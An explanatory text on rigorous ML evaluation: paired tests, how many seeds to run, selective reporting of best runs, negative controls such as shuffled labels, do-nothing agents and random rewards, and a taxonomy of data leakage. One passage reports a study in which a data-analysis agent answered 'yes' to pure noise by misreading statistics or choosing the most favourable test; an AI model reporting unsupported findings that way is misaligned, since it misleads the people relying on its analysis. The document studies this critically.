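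Fortunately, a claim concerns the difference between two methods, and an easy set of questions raises both scores. A *paired comparison* uses this by subtracting the scores question by question. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the last term, the covariance, is large if A and B tend to succeed on the same questions. Wang works through an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, for models that solve about half of them. If one treats the two scores as unrelated, a gain has to reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the tasks lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers per task lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing costs nothing except keeping the result for each question.

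Wang found across many benchmarks that, when each model answers each question once, the standard error of the paired gain is roughly that of one model's score. On 30 questions at 30% accuracy, that standard error is 8.4 points, so a gain would have to exceed 1.96 × 8.4, or about 16 points (five questions), to be significant. When the individual results are available, the exact method is to count the questions that only one of the two programs got right, as in the X-ray calculation. This is McNemar's test, which Krishnamachari (2026) recommends in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* for comparing two methods on the same test set.

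These formulas assume that nobody chose which run to report. Suppose a team runs one method ten times and publishes the best score. If scores are normally distributed and Φ(x) is the chance that a run falls below x, measured in standard deviations from the mean, the chance that all ten do is Φ(x)¹⁰. The best of ten then averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for the best of three and 1.87 for the best of 20. In real sets of ten runs, the best score varies around that average. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and its best run reached 26.4%, or 1.8 standard deviations above that. Another agent's best run was 1.0 standard deviations above its mean.

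On AIME'24, the best of ten runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B would score about 28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8 = 36.1%. A team could report that run as a gain of more than seven points over the same model's average. Choosing a seed by its test score is a form of leakage, and the section on leakage describes direct measurements of its effect.

### Published gains, measured again

Hochlehnert and colleagues used their findings to re-examine recent papers. Several teams had further trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Hochlehnert's group ran the published models on one type of rented machine with one harness, using the best settings for each model and ten seeds on the small tests. They conclude that most of these models show no meaningful improvement. In their main chart, the gains on AIME'24 fall within the range of the starting model's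 own runs.

The table leaves out two models whose makers aimed for shorter answers. The standard errors of the gains are calculated from the reported standard deviations and account only for randomness in the answers.

| Model | AIME'24 score, with standard deviation | Gain on AIME'24 | Standard error of that gain | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | – | – |
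| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | +0.2 | 2.4 | −1.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | +2.6 | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | +1.0 | 2.1 | +2.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | +3.3 | 2.4 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | +6.0 | 2.3 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | +7.6 | 2.0 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | +8.3 | 2.6 | +8.0 |

The three Open-RS models are the clearest failures. Their developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but almost none of that improvement remains. The chart's comparison is too strict for some of the other models because it judges ten-run averages against the range of single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run. Measured against the uncertainty in the averages, STILL-3, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR did beat the starting model on these 30 problems, by 2.6 to 3.7 standard errors. On the next year's problems, AIME'25, which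 are a stricter test, STILL-3's gain largely disappears and FastCuRL's shrinks, while DeepScaleR's holds up. This agrees with the researchers' conclusion that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

Some kinds of training did work. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not previously been trained on worked solutions from a reasoning model, and reinforcement learning raised its MATH500 score from 64.3% to as much as 79.4%. Models that were trained on such solutions improved on nearly every test. A gain of 15 points on 500 questions is much harder to get by luck than a gain of five points on 30.

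This independent rerun repeated the tests but not the training, so it can show that a published model is no better than its starting point, but not whether the same training method would produce a better or worse model next time. Some of the reported gains may also have come from scoring the starting model too low, which is a baseline problem.

### How many seeds to run

The number of runs depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the smallest gain worth detecting, g. If a team runs each method n times, the standard error of the difference between the averages is σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true gain has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting g = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

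n ≈ 16 (σ/g)² runs of each method.

A gain as large as the standard deviation therefore needs 16 runs of each method, a gain twice as large needs four, and a gain half as large needs 64. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical for the coding agents, a two-point gain needs nine runs of each method and a one-point gain needs 36, the same numbers that Bjarnason and colleagues give.

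A reader who has only one published run of each method can use the same reasoning for an even quicker check. The standard error of the gain is then about 1.4σ, so a gain below roughly 3σ could easily be chance. On SWE-bench Verified, this makes single-run gains of up to about four points doubtful.

The rule requires a value for σ. If the only randomness is in how the model answers, σ is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is now the number of questions, and this limit can be calculated without any runs. For AIME'24 at 30% accuracy the limit is 8.4 points, so 45 runs are enough to detect a five-point gain. Running the baseline ten times first would probably show a smaller σ. If σ were the 4.8 points measured above, 15 runs would be enough. An estimate from ten runs is still rough, since the true value could be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Partly for such reasons, Krishnamachari advises at least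 ten seeds and calls 30 comfortable.

The runs also have to repeat the right part of the experiment. Krishnamachari warns against *pseudoreplication*, which means counting observations as independent when they are not, and gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run and claims a million observations. Similarly, a model that answers 500 questions 64 times still comes from one training run. If the claim is that a training method works better, the team has to train again with new seeds. The standard error across questions cannot replace these runs, because a training seed can shift the answers to many questions together.

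Retraining with a new seed changes some results much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Its accuracy varied over a range of 7.7 points across training seeds, more than with any change the researchers tried to the data or recipe. The share of reasoning in Greek stayed at 100% across the same seeds, so one run would have been enough to support a claim about language but not about accuracy. By contrast, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations across three training seeds of under 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model that writes code, and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a smaller one.

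When σ is small, a few seeds can be enough to show whether a gain repeats. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares a new training method with a baseline on the average of 14 benchmarks. With three training seeds, the gains were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. Their mean is 3.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.64 to 4.65 and p = 0.012. The interval is wide for such consistent gains because the spread is hard to estimate from three values. It also applies only to those 14 benchmarks, since changing the training seed doesn't change the test questions.

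### Does determinism hide the variation?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to the effort to make language models repeat themselves exactly. They argue that a model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and that forcing it to give one answer per prompt hides that distribution. A dangerous reply that appears once in a hundred attempts may never show up in a deterministic test. They prefer stable distributions of answers and stable meaning to identical text, although they grant that identical text is valuable for debugging and some audits.

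Ten deterministic runs on one machine give the same score ten times, so they count as a single observation. Their standard deviation is zero, which would make any gain look certain in a careless calculation. If the model would solve a problem half the time when sampling, that problem counts as always solved or never solved in the deterministic runs. Another laboratory with different GPUs may get a different score that is equally repeatable.

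Setting the temperature to zero to make results repeatable can change what the test measures. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Another agent's two scores were nearly equal, at 63.5% and 63.8%. Comparing both agents at temperature zero would have penalised the first by 11 points.

But the objection is weaker against batch-invariant kernels, because they fix the arithmetic and not the choice of tokens. A team can use them at an ordinary temperature with ten seeds, get ten different scores, and still rerun any one of them exactly. The scores measure the variation, and the exact reruns make it possible to trace an odd result to its cause. Exact reruns also provide a sensitive smoke test. If a code change should leave the output alone and even one token differs, the change did something unintended.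 In reinforcement learning, exact arithmetic can matter for the training itself. Thinking Machines Lab found that small numerical differences between the program that generated answers and the one that learned from them made a training run collapse unless the engineers corrected for the mismatch. The run needed no correction when both programs used identical arithmetic.

It is more doubtful that higher precision also reduces the number of runs a claim needs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it does, because rounding adds to the variation from sampling. They averaged 16 sampled runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 in each of six configurations, and the averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, however, BF16 had the lower standard deviation, 0.4 points compared with 0.7 in FP32. Single runs of this model had a standard deviation of 6.3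 points in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so averages of 16 would have one of about 1.6 points from sampling alone. On MATH500, higher precision reduced the variation for all four models, but by less than half a point. A team that already averages over sampled answers would usually do better to use the computing time that FP32 requires to run twice as many seeds.

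## Control runs in which no effect should appear

A result that repeats can still be wrong. A control run with the signal removed can expose the flaw even if nobody knows where to look for it.

1. The control run contains no signal.
2. Without a signal, a sound experiment finds no effect.
3. This experiment finds one.
4. So at least part of what it finds comes from something other than the signal.

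The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true, but the first two may not be. Some signal may survive the attempt to remove it, and a sound experiment may find a small effect by luck, so one control run is rarely enough. Even a clear failure doesn't show how much of the original gain is false, because a flaw may add less to the score when there is a real signal to find.

A clean control run is evidence only that the experiment doesn't create effects out of nothing. If a flaw depends on a real pattern in the data, removing the signal also removes the pattern, so the control doesn't detect the flaw.

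### Shuffling the labels

Suppose a team has a table with one row per patient, columns of measurements, and a column for the diagnosis, which is the label. As with the X-rays, shuffling the labels and rerunning everything should bring the AUC down to about 0.5. According to *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, a much higher AUC may point to leakage or to an error in training or evaluation.

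Shuffling clearly exposes the common mistake of using all the labels to pick the most useful columns. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, illustrate it with 60 rows, 10,000 columns of random numbers and random labels. In the flawed version, the analyst ranks the columns on all 60 rows, keeps the best, and then starts *cross-validation*, which divides the rows into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The model gets 56 of 60 labels right (93.3%), although there is nothing to learn. If the analyst repeats the ranking inside each training portion, the model gets 31 right (51.7%).

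These counts are realistic, although Baygin and colleagues made them up for teaching. With 60 rows, the correlation between a random column and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best of 10,000 columns will reach about 0.5 by luck, and the best 20 will all be near 0.4 or above. These correlations hold in the test rows too, because the labels of those rows were used to choose the columns. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) traces the discovery of this mistake to a 2002 study by Ambroise and McLachlan, who found severely biased error estimates in gene-expression research.

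Shuffling the labels also reveals how much a score is inflated by trying many models and reporting the best test result. On 200 test rows with shuffled, evenly split labels, each model's accuracy averages 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points, but the best of 100 independent models would average about 59%. Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels exposes this inflation. Retraining only the winning model misses it, because a single model's accuracy would still be about 50%.

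The shuffle therefore has to come before every step that reads the labels. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measured the effect of this on Depresjon, a dataset of activity recordings from people with and without depression. Repeating the model selection after each shuffle raised the average shuffled score by 0.044 and the 95th percentile from 0.676 to 0.715. A real score of 0.70 would look significant against 0.676 but not against 0.715. The paper warns that the rise alone is not evidence of an inflated score, since the selection used only the training data.

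There are three well-known faults that label shuffling usually misses.

If a row is in the training set and its duplicate is in the test set, a model can look up the answer. A control that shuffles the labels does not detect this leak, because the two copies then have unrelated labels and looking up the answer no longer helps. Related rows cause the same problem. In another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, 30 people each contribute 20 recordings of brain activity. Accuracy is 97.0% if the analyst splits the recordings at random and 71.0% if each person's recordings stay together. The remedy here is to shuffle the labels between people instead of between recordings. Each person's recordings then still share one label, so a model that recognises people can still exploit it, and the control score should stay high.

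Some features stand in for the outcome. In a dataset for predicting pneumonia, a column might record whether the patient received antibiotics for it, which doctors decide after the diagnosis. This column predicts the real labels almost perfectly but has no relation to the shuffled ones, so a control run with shuffled labels will not reveal the leak.

Analysts often scale each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate these statistics from all rows, some information about the test set gets into training. But the calculation never uses the labels, so this leak can't help a model predict shuffled labels.

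Researchers often use the same shuffles as a significance test, measuring how far the real score lies above the shuffled ones. Duplicates and columns that stand in for the outcome can also make a result look better supported on this test, because they raise the real score but not the shuffled ones. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes an auditing package for R, calls its shuffling test "diagnostic rather than dispositive" for this reason. The package scans separately for near-duplicates and for columns that follow the outcome too closely.

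### Hiding the end of the question

Language models are hard to retrain on shuffled data, so they need a different control. A tester can remove just enough of each question to make it unanswerable, instead of removing the whole input as in the blank-input test for training code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 53.6% of the problems correctly and reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6%, while Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4% correctly.

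In one example, a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It generated the rest of the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

A model can sometimes guess the answer from the opening of a problem, so even one that never saw the problems in training may score above zero. Wu and colleagues estimated the effect of guessing with a newer set of problems, LiveMathBench. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 2.0% correctly and Llama answered 1.0%. Guessing therefore explains very little of Qwen's 53.6% on MATH500, and the model most likely saw those problems in training. If method A uses a Qwen model and baseline B uses a Llama model, much of A's gain on MATH500 could come from memorization.

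### Agents that do nothing

The simplest control for an agent benchmark is an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried this on τ-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests by reading and changing a database. On the airline tasks, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the scorer accepts an unchanged database as correct. The problem is smaller on the retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an agent can pass 5 of 115 without taking any action.

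When the fare rules forbid a requested change, an agent that reads them and refuses deserves to pass, but an agent that crashes at the start gets the same score. This can distort a comparison between two agents, because if A gives up more often than B, A passes more of these impossible tasks just by giving up.

A do-nothing run can also reveal mistakes in the scoring program. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an agent read a chapter it had to summarise and then stopped. The harness marked the empty submission as invalid but still gave it a perfect score. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project to translate database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One metric compared the behaviour of the old and new code and counted two empty outputs as identical. Since the original code produced no output in 11 of the first 20 units, an empty translation scored well. It beat the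 real agent on every headline metric the project had published by then. The paper's rule is to reject any headline metric on which a working agent doesn't clearly beat the empty one.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) builds the control into the score itself. If s is the agent's score, b the score for uninformative answers and a the highest possible score, the benchmark reports

(s − b)/(a − b),

so an agent that delivers nothing gets about zero. On this scale, the GPT-4o agent's 35% on the airline tasks would become (35 − 38)/(100 − 38), or about −5%.

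### Random rewards in training

A control run can also test a training method. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a language model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. The control replaces the program with a coin toss. The widely used algorithm GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. With coin tosses, this normalized reward averages zero for every answer, so training should not systematically favor any of them. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues expect performance to stay flat when averaged over seeds.

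In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH500. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, but random rewards, which should have had no effect, raised it by 21.4. Rewarding only incorrect answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from such spurious rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm itself favours outputs the model already tends to produce. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, typically 20%, a rule known as *clipping*. A token at 50% can therefore gain ten percentage points in one update, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run any. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random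 rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" achieved much of the improvement without any training, raising its score by 15 points.

Oertell and colleagues found further evidence of such a bias. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, while a simpler algorithm did not. On mathematics, the model's performance stayed flat under random rewards with two algorithms that don't use clipping. GRPO improved the model with one seed and harmed it with another, so a single control run could have supported either conclusion.

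But clipping is probably not the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained the same Qwen model, and that scores often rose with clipping turned off. They also saw gains in a strong Llama model. They argue that random rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are already correct. This helps explain why strong models train more steadily, but it explains the gains less convincingly, because in their own formula the average push towards correct answers under random rewards is zero however strong the model is.

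Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from spurious rewards to memorised test problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence that training on spurious rewards makes a contaminated model better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions. Wu and colleagues also point out that the official chat format lowers the Qwen model's starting score, so part of the apparent gain is adaptation to the format.

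Memorization can't explain everything either, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems. The state of the starting model evidently matters too. The team compared two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of general training and one from early in a later stage with more task-focused data. Both were trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier version 0.6.

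The most striking result from that experiment deserves less weight. One run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points. But the average gain across all 16 runs was 4.5 points, or 72 points in total, so the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the cause an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The control is useful even if the cause is unknown. If a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 20 points, it has done no better than random rewards did, and the gain is not evidence that the reward taught the model anything. However, the 7.7-point difference between the gains from correct rewards (29.1 points) and random rewards (21.4 points) does not measure how much the correct rewards contributed, because the two kinds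 of training can improve a model in different ways. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code first rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Shao and colleagues recommend random rewards as a standard comparison, along with tests on several families of models.

### Agents that analyse noise

An AI agent that analyses data can find a pattern where none exists and still write a polished report. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* tests for this with a control run and repeated small changes. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). For the control, they shuffled every column independently, which destroys all relationships between columns.

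They also made five changes that should not affect a competent analyst:

- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with generic ones
- swapping the column names around while leaving their descriptions in place
- telling the agent that the answer is probably yes
- telling the agent that the answer is probably no

They ran each change 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, for 200 runs per dataset.

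The **Yes check** asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of the 100 answers, and a dataset passed if fewer than 5% of the resampled averages were 50 or below. The **Overlap check** asks whether the agent responds differently to real data and noise. It smooths each set of 100 answers into a curve and measures the area that the two curves share:

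OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx.

Identical curves give 1 and completely separate ones give 0. A dataset passed if the overlap was below 0.2.

| Question | Average answer, shuffled data | Average answer, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
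| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Do footballers with darker skin get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
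| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simpler page layout help dyslexic people read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

According to the paper's abstract, six datasets lack good support for a "yes", but the introduction mentions only one. The counts differ because, as the table shows, the agent's average answer was "no" for five of the six. Those five had no average "yes" to overturn, although a single run could still have produced a "yes". Only the schools question had an average answer of "yes" and failed the Overlap check. Failing both checks is not a sign of error, because "no" may be the right answer.

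Even the schools result looks more like inconsistent answers than a pattern found in noise. The agent's average was 38 points higher on the real data than on the shuffled data. The curves overlap because its answers on the real data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and some were as low as its answers on the shuffled data. The outcome also depends on the cut-off, since the schools question would have passed at 0.3 and the mortgage question would have failed at 0.1.

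In some runs the agent answered "yes" to pure noise, either because it misread the statistics or because it tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one. In one misreading, on the shuffled affairs data, it reported p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which indicate no detectable effect, but still answered 80.

The researchers validated the checks by generating outcomes with a known amount of signal. When there was no signal, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, the answers generally rose and the overlap fell. The researchers then tried a stricter control, in which the comparison data contained a weak signal that explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. The mortgage and football questions no longer passed under this control, because the agent tended to answer "yes" even when the signal was that weak.

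A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a rerun would give a higher answer. This takes less compute than repeating the analysis, but the estimates correlated only weakly with the actual frequency (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data). Repeated runs are more informative, and 200 aren't always needed. For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs on the real data usually gave the same verdict as the full set, while the mortgage question needed nearly all 100.

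## Data leakage inside the experiment

Shuffling the labels does not reveal duplicate patients or columns that stand in for the diagnosis, so leakage needs separate checks. Leakage breaks the third assumption behind the X-ray claim, that the test data were new to both programs.

### What counts as leakage

Leakage is the use of information that would not be available for new cases. Most often, the information is unavailable because it dates from after the moment of prediction, as Ghani, Walsh and Wang (2020) report from their own projects in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*. The analyst has this later information because the whole history is in one file.

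Whether a column leaks depends on when the model has to predict. Suppose a hospital record has a field for a laboratory culture, and the laboratory enters the result two days after a doctor diagnoses pneumonia. Using this field is leakage in a program that diagnoses patients on arrival, because the field will be blank for every new patient. But a program that predicts on the third day which pneumonia patients will need intensive care can legitimately use it.

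A field that describes the past but was filled in later is harder to judge. For example, a patient who smokes was a smoker before arriving. But if doctors mostly ask about smoking after they have diagnosed pneumonia, any entry in the field, even "no", suggests that a diagnosis had already been made. A rule that admits every fact that was true on arrival would include this field. The rule should instead depend on what the field contained on arrival, and checking that requires the time of each entry. Many datasets keep only the final state of the record, so the table alone can't show what was there earlier.

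The definition also permits some dubious columns. If a nurse writes "suspected pneumonia" before the X-ray, a program may use the note without leakage, but the doctor learns very little if the program mostly repeats it.

### Eight types and 648 papers

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the word more broadly. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), they sort leakage into three groups with eight types. The table gives an example of each for a program that detects pneumonia.

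| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set | The team scores the program on the X-rays it learned from |
| | Joint preprocessing | The team fills in missing measurements using all patients |
| | Joint feature selection | The team picks the most useful columns using all patients |
| | Duplicates | The same X-ray is in both sets under two file names |
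| Illegitimate features | Stand-in for the outcome | A column records antibiotics for pneumonia |
| Test set differs from the cases of interest | Temporal leakage | The program learns from this year's patients and predicts last year's |
| | Dependent cases | Two X-rays of one patient are in different sets |
| | Biased sampling | The test set leaves out the borderline cases |

Biased sampling can inflate a score as much as leakage can, though it isn't leakage in the narrower sense because no information about the test cases reaches the model.

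To see how common these errors are, Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had found them in their own fields. Their 2022 preprint counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields, and the journal version a year later counted 294. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running version of the survey, listed 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Of the 41 reviews on the list, 14 found papers with the elementary error of having no separate test set.

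Twenty of the reviews state how many papers they examined. Together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers (55%), and the rate in individual reviews ranged from 15% to 100%. The overall figure probably overstates the rate in science as a whole, because people tend to review a field's methods when they already suspect problems, and the list leaves out reviews that found no errors. One review of research on predicting court decisions also accounts for 156 of the 648 papers.

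### Predicting civil wars

A count of affected papers doesn't show whether their conclusions were wrong. To find out, Kapoor and Narayanan (2021), in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Of 15 recent papers that tested predictions on separate data, 12 had published their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, all of them leakage. These four were also the only ones of the 12 that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

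If four of the 12 papers had errors at random, the chance of it being exactly those four would have been 1 in 495. The match is a little less striking than those odds suggest, because Kapoor and Narayanan knew what each paper claimed and may have read the bold claims more closely. They also found the errors by reading the code and mostly didn't rerun the other papers, so some of the remaining eight may have errors too.

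In the first of the four papers, by Muchlinski and colleagues, over 95% of the test set's values were missing. Seventy of its 90 variables were blank in every row. The team filled the gaps with an *imputation* model, which learns how the columns are related and supplies plausible values. They ran it on the training and test data together and included the outcome as a column. The filled-in test values therefore reflected whether a war had broken out, and they made up most of the supposedly unseen test set.

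Two more papers, one by Colaresi and Mahmood and one by Wang, reused a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski's team had already filled in. Wang set out to correct other mistakes in the Muchlinski paper but missed the leakage. Because all three studies shared this error, they were not the independent support for the same conclusion that they appeared to be.

The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, predicted war using every column of an older dataset, including columns that recorded civil wars according to other datasets. With those columns removed, no model did better than predicting that each country would stay as it was the year before.

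After the errors were corrected, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.015 AUC in the fourth, Wang's. Rerunning the original code would not have revealed the errors, since it gave almost exactly the published figures for three of the four papers and the same ranking of models for the other. Kapoor and Narayanan also report that nobody could have found the errors from the text of the papers.

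Leakage changed the comparison even though the simple and complex models used the same faulty data. A flexible model can often extract more from leaked information than a simple one can, and the difference then appears as a gain.

### How much each kind adds

Simon Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* measures the size of these effects on 2,047 tabular datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. The median dataset has about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. In each experiment, Roth analysed a dataset correctly and then again with one deliberate leak, using the same training/test split, and compared the AUCs. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, did much the same on eight datasets. The table shows the average change in AUC.

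| Leak | *Which Leakage Types Matter?* | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling columns using all rows | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all rows | – | −0.001 |
| Choosing columns using all rows | +0.001, or +0.018 with many columns | +0.019 |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome in all rows | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Stopping training when the test score is best | +0.008 | – |
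| Reporting the best of ten models on the test set | +0.040 | – |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds | +0.045 | – |
| Training on copies of test rows | +0.013 to +0.026 in flexible models | +0.015 |
| Ignoring time order | +0.023 where time matters | – |

The most familiar textbook warning is not to scale the columns before splitting the data, but this leak is the least harmful. None of Roth's experiments with scaling, encoding categories as numbers or similar steps raised the AUC by more than 0.005, and a chain of several such steps lowered it by 0.007. An average over 1,900 rows barely changes when a few hundred of them are test rows, and it contains no information about their labels. For the same reason, Sharma's use of medians to fill in missing values did no harm, even though the medians were computed partly from test rows. Muchlinski's imputation also used the test rows, but it was disastrous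 because its model used the outcome.

The fourth row of the table shows how labels leak into the model's inputs. Analysts often replace a category, such as a postcode, with the share of positive cases in it. If they calculate that share from all rows, each test row's own label is part of its input. In a category with c rows, that label has a weight of about 1/c. Sharma tested this with a column of random categories unrelated to the outcome. The encoded column raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.059 when categories had about two rows each, by 0.029 with five and by 0.006 with fifty.

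The two largest figures in the table are the least certain. Roth compared the best of ten models on the test set with one model picked at random, so part of the 0.040 is the legitimate benefit of choosing a good model, which a validation set could also have provided. Roth estimates that this part is small for tables with about 2,000 rows but accounts for most of the effect in tables with 10,000 or more. When there was only one model to choose from, the "best" model was also a random pick and the two sides should have tied, yet the leaky side scored 0.021 lower on average. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise should average out over 2,047 tables, and this difference is about 25 standard errors. Some other difference between the two sides must be involved, so 0.040 is only a rough figure.

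The 0.045 gain for seeds is probably too high. In a second experiment, Roth found that picking the best of ten seeds gained 0.016 for random forests (models that average many decision trees) and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed. The lower figure fits better with the variation Roth measured. The standard deviation between seeds was typically 0.0027 for random forests, so the best of ten should be only about 0.004 above the average. The mean gain can be larger if a few tables vary much more than the typical one, but 0.045 would be hard to reach.

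Roth reports that the seed effect is nearly gone in tables with 5,000 rows. A chance effect like this should shrink with the square root of the number of rows, from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000. The measured value was 0.007, but the larger tables came from a different group, so it is unclear at how many rows the effect disappears.

Choosing the metric after seeing the results works in a similar way. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets using six common metrics, and the winner depended on the metric in 31% of the datasets.

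Duplicates inflate scores most in models that can memorise single rows. Roth ranked six methods by how consistently duplicates inflated their scores. Naive Bayes and logistic regression, which fit only broad patterns, ranked lowest. Unrestricted decision trees, which can fit every training row exactly, ranked highest. When the share of duplicates reached 30%, they inflated decision trees' scores by 0.064 more than logistic regression's.

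For a claim that A beats B, the difference between how much leakage inflates each model's score matters more than the average inflation. In Sharma's experiment, duplicates raised the AUC of random forests by 0.026 and of logistic regression by 0.007. If A is a random forest and B is logistic regression, duplicates alone would give A a gain of about 0.019. Leakage can also hide a real gain. Choosing columns on all rows raised the AUC of logistic regression by about 0.025 and of random forests by 0.007, so it would reduce A's lead by about 0.018.

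In one case, leakage reversed the ranking of two methods. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model's internal activity to detect false answers to questions about scientists. The data contain several questions about each person. When the researchers kept each person's questions together, their own method beat a small neural network by 0.824 to 0.681 on one subset of questions with the model Mistral. When they split the questions at random, the neural network won by 0.867 to 0.846. The random split put questions about the same people in both the training and test data, which raised the network's score by 0.186 and the other method's by only 0.022.

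That result concerns language models and is much larger than the one group effect in Roth's study, a difference of 0.01 on a dataset of advertising clicks. Roth could measure this effect on only one dataset because most public tables no longer contain the columns that identify people or customers.

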